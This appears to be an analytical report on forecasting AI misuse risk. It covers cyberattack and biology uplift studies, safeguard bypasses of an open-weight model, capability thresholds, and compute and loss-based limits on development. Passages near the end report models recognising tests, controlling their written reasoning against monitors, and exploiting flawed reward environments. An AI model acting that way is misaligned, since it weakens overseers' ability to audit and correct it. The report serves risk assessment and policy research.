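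An attacker may also need only one success. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k, so an attacker who succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of getting into at least one of 100 companies. The chance is much lower for an attacker who tries the same method 100 times on one company, because whatever stopped the first attempt will probably stop the rest.

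A failed break-in can reveal the attacker's methods or lead to an arrest, which matters more to a spy than to someone sending scam emails from abroad.

### Cost per success

The average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 2 percent of the time, each success costs $5,000 on average. If a new model cuts the cost of an attempt to $10 and raises the success rate to 10 percent, the average falls to $100. This is a 50-fold drop because attempts are ten times cheaper and succeed five times as often.

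The effect on the number of attackers depends on how many people have small budgets. Suppose the new model used ten times the training compute of the old one:

| Number of people who can afford a given cost | Increase in people who can afford a success | Elasticity with respect to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Inversely proportional to the cost | 50 times | 1.70 |
| Inversely proportional to its square root | 7 times | 0.85 |

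The same model gives increasing returns in the first case and diminishing returns in the second. A benchmark can't show which case applies, because that depends on attackers' budgets. The table also leaves out people who could already afford an attack. They can now pay for 50 times as many if they can find enough targets.

Epoch AI measured the cost per success in a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. GLM-5.3 built working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. It worked from software patches that had not yet reached users, so such an exploit loses most of its value once the patch arrives. The $1,000 also does not cover the cost of finding victims and profiting from the access.

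### Missing complements

Most attacks require things that a model can't supply, such as materials, practical skill or a motive. Suppose a project has two stages that depend on knowledge, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and two physical stages, each with a 5 percent chance. The project succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that makes both knowledge stages certain raises that to once in 400. Further improvements in the model's knowledge don't raise the success rate, because only the physical stages can still fail.

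Anterola and colleagues point out that a lot of help with knowledge may barely raise an attacker's overall chance of success if the physical stages are still likely to fail. The absolute increase is indeed small, since the chance is still only 1 in 400, but expected harm has risen 25-fold. That matters a great deal if one success could kill thousands of people. A bottleneck eliminates the risk only if the attacker has no chance of getting past it. Anterola and colleagues also warn that a chain with only one route through each stage understates the danger. If an attacker could complete a stage in three independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance, the stage would succeed 14 percent of the time.

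A lack of motive can limit harm even when every other complement is available. A model that puts an attack within reach of a million people adds no harm if none of them wants to carry it out. AI may also change how often attackers try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* projects more attacks with AI in most scenarios, but fewer in the case of espionage by the best-resourced attackers.

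### Cyberattacks

Hacking requires few physical complements, so a test on a simulated network can cover most of an attack. Anterola and colleagues compiled results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise completely. Every model except GPT-4o could use 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
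| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose steadily, while complete attacks appeared suddenly in April 2026. Schaeffer's group found the same contrast between partial credit and exact matches in arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4.6's success rate below 5 percent, but ten failed attempts are too few to establish that. A model that succeeded on a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten in about one test out of 18.

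Performance also depends on how much compute the attacker spends running the model. On this network, using ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, an elasticity of at most 0.2, with no sign of a plateau. In a Lyptus Research study of 291 cyber tasks, described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, an elasticity of about 0.76. Returns to tokens diminish on both measures, but an attacker with a large token budget can get much more out of a model than a test with a small one suggests.

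Cyber skills can also improve at very different rates. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. The score for finding flaws rose from 77.2 to 84.5, while the score for exploiting them rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The odds of success rose 1.6-fold for finding flaws and 3.7-fold for exploiting them, so the difference is not just due to the first score being closer to 100. Averaging these scores into a general capability index would obscure the jump in exploitation, which is the change that matters most to a planner.

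Developers can weaken a specific skill by changing the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the hacking material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

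The removal therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. If attempts cost the same, it raised the cost per success by only 12 percent. The effect could be larger on harder targets. The odds of success fell 2.2-fold, and a similar fall where success is rare would roughly double the cost per success. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open model from extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

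Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but weak safeguards are a general problem with open-weight models, because users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

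The delay before open models catch up with closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cyber version of Epoch AI's capability index. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Epoch AI cautions that some scores come from only a few tests.

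The estimated lag is shorter for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The two estimates use different models and dates, so they do not prove that open models lag further in hacking than in other skills. But a planner who relied on the general figure would expect about half as much time to prepare as one who used the cyber figure.

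Anthropic tried to use this delay by first giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights became public in late August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a defender who takes six months to install a patch would not have finished in time.

The number of known flaws is a poor measure of harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and a wave of critical disclosures in October that strained emergency responders. Attackers have exploited only a few percent of publicly known flaws, partly because writing a reliable exploit took skilled work. Models that write exploits for $1,000 reduce the need for that skill. Attackers would still need time, suitable targets and a way to profit, so doubling the number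 of known flaws need not double the damage.

Success on a simulated network also overstates what a model can do against a well-defended one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by a British and an American government institute. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

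### Biology

Biological attacks depend much more on physical work, and the evidence on whether models help is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets where the two were compared. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Similarly, the professionals in Merali's study made strong models' drafts worse.

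In a laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on a series of tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus:

| | With models | Internet only |
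|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant among all participants. The confidence interval for the core sequence runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the experiment can't rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

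The contrast between the two studies suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle in the laboratory, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Hong's participants had trouble getting accurate answers for one task in particular, and better models might remove that difficulty. The models date from mid-2025, so the small effect is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

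The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers lack. The results therefore cover the effect of models on skill, but not on access to materials and equipment. However, five people completed the core sequence without a model's help, which shows that lack of practical skill is not an absolute barrier, at least for the harmless materials in the trial.

The main factors differ between the two domains:

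| Factor | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People able and willing to try | many, often for money | very few |
| Cost of a failed attempt | mostly computing time | weeks of physical work and a risk of discovery |
| Effect of models on success | large and growing in tests | large on computer-based tasks, small in the laboratory |
| Damage per success | usually limited | potentially enormous |

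Most of the increase in expected harm from cyberattacks could come from many cheap attempts. For biology, it would come from small changes in the chance of a very rare event, which are much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a numerical threshold for biology.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies deal with this uncertainty by setting thresholds on the curve in advance. A company's safety framework describes a dangerous ability, and the company tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, or the company can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring, restricted access or better protection against theft of the model. The threshold requires a decision even though risk increases gradually and the curve may not bend there.

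Companies define their thresholds for dangerous capabilities differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk covers a model that can carry out complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the consequence, "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold in the February 2026 version that Anterola and colleagues examined, although its Mythos Preview model completed more attacks than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, but outsiders had no stated rule against which to check that decision. Frameworks also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

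Developers have mostly applied biological thresholds as a precaution. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without "definitive evidence" that it was. Hong's trial, which tested models from the same summer, found no significant effect on novices' success. The precaution can still be justified. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $100 billion loss, they are worthwhile when the chance that they are needed exceeds 1 in 10,000.

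Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for cyber risk. New safeguards would begin when a model, given 100 million tokens per attempt, completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. To guard against a lucky result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they specify, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition, so the rule gives no protection against luck. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and 95 percent in 60.

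The harm from a model also depends on who can use it. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year and estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $68 billion. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI also helps defenders. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require access controls that cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. These figures depend on the researchers' own assumptions, but they show why a threshold should specify how the company will release the model as well as what the model can do.

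### Sizing a warning margin

A company that tests its models every six months can miss up to six months of progress. If an ability doubles every d months and T months pass between tests, it can grow unobserved by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. A threshold meant to give warning before the ability becomes dangerous must therefore be at most 1/2.8, or about 35 percent, of the dangerous level. If harm grows as the square of ability, the same six months can raise harm eightfold.

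A full margin also has to allow for the time it takes to install safeguards, for sudden jumps and for attackers who spend more on running the model than the testers did. The Lyptus Research study found that cyber time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. Using the Lyptus doubling time throughout, a developer that needs two months to install safeguards would calculate its margin like this:

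| Reason for the margin | Factor |
|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 2.1 |
| Two months to install safeguards | 1.3 |
| A jump of seven months | 2.3 |
| Attackers who use five times the tokens | 3.4 |
| All four combined | 21 |

If experts considered a 40-hour horizon dangerous, the warning threshold would have to be about two hours. GPT-5.3 Codex, with a horizon of 3.1 hours on the smaller token budget, would have crossed it in February 2026.

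Better testing can shrink the margin. A developer that tests every two months and gives the model as many tokens as an attacker would use needs a margin of about 4, which puts the threshold at 10 hours instead of two. Frequent tests cost money, but with a wide margin, developers impose safeguards on models that are not yet dangerous, and staff learn to expect false alarms.

### How forecasts of specific abilities have fared

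OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's average score on coding problems from smaller models, which shows that some abilities can be predicted this way. Forecasts of dangerous abilities have a worse record. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, so anyone extending that trend would have expected its abilities in about November 2026 instead of April.

The trend has also sped up. Lyptus Research estimates that cyber horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Over two years, the slower rate gives 5.5-fold growth and the faster one 18.5-fold, so a planner who relied on the longer history would underestimate growth by a factor of 3.4 if the faster rate continued.

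Developers have misjudged their own models too. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues still bypassed those safeguards in most of their tests.

In biology, the error has probably gone the other way. High scores on written tests led many researchers to worry that models would greatly help novices in the laboratory, but Hong's trial found at most a modest benefit. During the trial, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced.

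These cases are too few to establish a general bias in either direction, but they suggest that a forecast is more trustworthy when the test covers the whole harmful activity. The simulated network includes most of the steps of a real intrusion, while a written biology test covers only one input to a long physical process.

### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

Warning gives a developer time to make a model safer, but the developer must still choose to spend resources on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model in which developers race to build the best system and divide their compute between performance and safety. Spending more on performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while spending more on safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The "safety tax" is the extra resources needed to build a safe system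 instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

Performance p and safety s follow two power laws:

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B are constants. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β are the elasticities of safety and performance with respect to the compute spent on each. The exponent θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

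If cheaper compute leads a developer to multiply both kinds of spending by a factor k, safety changes by a factor of

k^(α − θβ)

Safety falls if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that doubling performance takes four times the compute. If θ is 0.5, a system twice as capable needs twice the safety compute to stay equally safe, so a developer that quadruples both performance and safety compute ends up safer. If θ is 1.5, the system needs eight times the safety compute, and the same developer ends up less safe. With θ at 1.5 and both kinds of compute growing fivefold a year, as compute for training runs has recently, odds of 9 to 1 against disaster would drop to about 6 to 1 after a year, raising the risk from 10 to 14 percent.

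Developers may change their split as compute gets cheaper, so Jensen and colleagues also calculated what competing developers would choose. For identical developers, they again found that more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ exceeds α/β. They could not prove this in general, so they checked it by computer for many combinations of values.

The effect of cheap compute also depends on who gets it. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. The first result assumes that a developer gains nothing from better performance beyond beating its rivals, which is doubtful for companies whose customers pay for better models.

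Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ, and its value may differ between dangers. A developer could estimate the combination that matters by recording how much safety compute each new model needs to reach the same failure rate as the previous one. If that amount grows faster than the compute used for performance, cheaper chips will make the developer's models less safe unless it gives safety a growing share of its compute.

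## Loss, compute and capability scores as limits on development

A threshold for a particular danger works only if somebody has a test for that danger. Lawmakers and AI companies have also looked for a general measure of a model's power that could trigger safety duties or pause development before anyone knows exactly what the model can do. Governments chose training compute as that measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for pretraining loss, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied that a limit on loss alone would stop some weaker models and allow stronger ones.

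### Compute thresholds in law

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure by counting chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 30,000 chips a little over three months. A company would struggle to hide that many chips or the power they draw.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement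 learning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Developers may cross these thresholds, but they take on extra duties when they do.

The same number of training operations produces a better model every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. After about 2.1 years, a fixed compute threshold would therefore allow models that would have taken ten times as many operations to train when the threshold was set.

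On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include some of the models that advanced the frontier. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. McCandlish added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold.

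Anthropic supported the California law, which sets a higher threshold, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic progress, after which legislators would have to cut the threshold again. Each cut also extends the rules to smaller developers and makes inspection harder. A three-month run of 10^25 operations needs only 3,000 chips.

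Kaplan, Anthropic's science chief, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Compute would perhaps still be its most important resource, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning.

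*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, describes this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more clusters inspectors would have to watch.

Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the newest training methods get the same results with about a third of the compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using those methods would still need 10^26 to match it. On these guesses, a new model as good as Fable 5 would still just reach the American threshold. After another year with a threefold gain, such a model would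 need only about a third of the threshold amount.

### Triggers based on effective compute

AI companies had seen early on that better algorithms would make a count of physical operations less reliable, so their first safety frameworks used effective compute. Anthropic's September 2023 framework called for new tests of dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold. OpenAI's December 2023 framework set the threshold at twofold growth, and Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

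Nobody can count effective compute directly, so a company must infer it from results. Anthropic's policy suggested cross-entropy loss as one measure. With Hoffmann's exponents, excess loss falls by 10 percent when effective compute doubles, 19 percent when it grows fourfold and 24 percent when it grows sixfold. A trigger based on effective compute can therefore amount, in practice, to a trigger based on loss. Such a trigger misses what a model learns after pretraining, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests about every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

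### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers openly use loss as a shared safety measure. He describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of text, and most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence this creates. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, a measure of compression should give warning of them, whether the improvement came from more chips or better algorithms, and whether people or AI systems did the research.

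Loss also has practical advantages as a safety measure, according to 机器之心. It sums up broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them time to prepare for a stronger model.

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has calculated the measure on internal code that it keeps out of training. Log-perplexity was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.90 for GPT-4o in 2024. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at 0.76.

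*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models at that level to recognise more often when they are being tested or trained, which would make the main auditing methods less reliable.

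He therefore wants developers to agree on a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The landmarks on OpenAI's curve are a weak basis for choosing a loss limit. Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Du's group found that some exam scores began to rise only below a particular loss, but that value held for one mix of text and one vocabulary. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown abilities, because the curve does not show where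 danger begins.

The limit could apply within months. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. Cotra and Denain estimated the recent pace from OpenAI's data as a fall of 0.156 a year. At that pace, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the pace before February 2026, 0.022 a year, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70. The time available to agree on a limit therefore depends on whether the acceleration is real and continues.

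### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have affected the shape of the curve. One possible cause is the change in vocabulary with GPT-4o, from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same code into fewer tokens, so each token covers more text and is harder to predict. If the new vocabulary needed 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.86 on the old scale.

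The published curve would then understate early progress and so exaggerate the later acceleration. But a switch in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

Ord has also objected to the use of code, because developers have emphasized code more in recent training and loss on code could therefore fall faster than loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous material, all more recent than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly.

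That weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because a correlation across many developers' models could hold even if one company suddenly shifted towards code. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its models' losses on ordinary prose.

Anthropic's losses provide a partial check on OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration. They fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November 2026, an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a pace of about 0.04 a year since April. The rate only doubled, and comparing an unreleased model with released ones exaggerates even that increase. Still, a measurement error at OpenAI could not have caused Anthropic's faster decline. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, so this comparison doesn't answer Ord's objection about code.

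METR estimates a 4-fold to 10-fold acceleration at OpenAI, according to 机器之心. METR has only a hypothesis for why the Epoch index showed no comparable change, and Techkoll points out that METR published it as a research note, with less review than its usual reports. Even if OpenAI's loss data are accurate, the relation between loss and the index does not seem stable enough to translate a limit on one into a limit on the other.

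### The compute behind a given loss

Loss does not reveal how much compute a developer used, either. Rearranging the scaling law gives the increase in effective compute needed to go from loss L₁ to a lower loss L₂:

increase = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/κ)

The answer depends heavily on the loss floor, E, which OpenAI has not published for its test code. The table uses Hoffmann's κ of 0.154. Its middle column covers a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and its last column covers the next step to 0.70:

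| Loss floor | Effective compute, 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute, 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 5.5 times |
| 0.6 | 73 times | 21 times |

If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a lab's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in a little over two months with no floor, and in more than 13 months with a floor of 0.6. The result also depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.101, the lowest of the newer values, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 6 times the effective compute with no floor and about 90 times with a floor of 0.5. These exponents all come from fits to other text, so the right value for OpenAI's code could be different.

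When the formula is applied to METR's two slopes, the slow years seem harder to explain than the recent speed-up. For the slow years, a fall of 0.022 a year at a loss of 0.90 implies that effective compute grew only 1.2-fold a year with no floor, or 1.4-fold with a floor of 0.5. For the speed-up, a fall of 0.156 a year at a loss of 0.80 implies 3.6-fold annual growth with no floor, or 29-fold with a floor of 0.5.

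Epoch AI's industry estimates imply growth of about 15-fold a year. This is between the last two figures, so the recent pace may be close to normal. OpenAI may have fallen behind that rate earlier because, as Mowshowitz infers, it was focusing on post-training.

An inspector could not work out how many chips a lab had used even from an exact figure for effective compute. Suppose the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 did take a 19-fold increase in effective compute. A lab whose algorithms had improved threefold a year for two years would get a factor of 9 from them and need only about twice the physical compute. A lab with no new algorithms would need 19 times as much to reach the same loss. A limit on loss would treat both labs alike, which is sensible if their models are equally dangerous, but inspectors could not enforce it by counting chips.

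### Why the labs' scales do not match

Kaplan responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心 gives the values, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss on the developer's own code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
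| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the two values come from different code and vocabularies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5 nats. Both have a loss of 0.2 nats per character, so dividing by characters removes the effect of vocabulary.

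It does not remove the effect of the text, since one company's code may be more repetitive than another's. An outside body could solve that by keeping a secret collection of new text and testing every lab's pretrained models on it. Ivanov did something similar with open models, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was too large to run on his machine. Closed labs would have to give the testers access to models that they now keep private.

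Until then, each lab could set a limit on its own scale. Mowshowitz argues that the change in loss within one family of models matters most at first. The GPT and Claude families have made similar progress since 2024. Loss fell by 16 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 15 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. Both families gained about 49 points on Anthropic's index.

Equal percentage cuts might therefore be a fair starting point for a joint limit, but two pairs of models are little evidence. The cuts could also require very different amounts of compute if the two collections of code have different floors. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only in their public one, which could distort the score comparison.

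### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss alone

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, partly because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning that separate GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in the table. A loss cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan uses the same two models to make this point. Scores also rose 10.5 points across Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its two successors with no measurable change in loss.

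This is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's full proposal, which also calls for other measurements. Still, Pachocki justified the emphasis on loss by saying that surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, and the reasoning models are a large exception.

Kaplan also warns that labs could easily make their loss look worse. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability its model assigns by 0.9 and gives the remaining 10 percent to a meaningless token that never occurs. The loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, at every point in the text. A model at 0.70 would then score about 0.81, which on OpenAI's scale hides eight months of progress at the recent pace. Anyone could recover the original model by ignoring the meaningless token. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have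 infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would easily catch tricks like these. Ordinary training choices are harder to police, because a lab may have good reasons for them. A lab could change how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use a method such as text diffusion, which does not rely on next-token prediction. Kaplan argues that such choices can raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning.

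Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a lab would sacrifice nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, the lab would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and he thinks auditors could detect false reports more easily.

He is still concerned that a cap on pretraining would encourage labs to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward good results. If a reward is badly designed, a model can learn to get high scores in unintended ways, and 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A lab could also evade the cap by moving next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

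To support the view that stronger pretraining is safer, Kaplan compares four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. An automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Pachocki expects such awareness to increase as loss falls.

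Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. Comparing two equally capable models, one with stronger pretraining and one with more reinforcement learning, would test his claim much more directly than the four Claude scores do, but nobody has published such a comparison.

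He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would test the strongest unreleased models. A lab would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

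Both companies have promised to admit such evaluators, although The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on pacing do not mention outside checks. They have also slowed down without a shared measure. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

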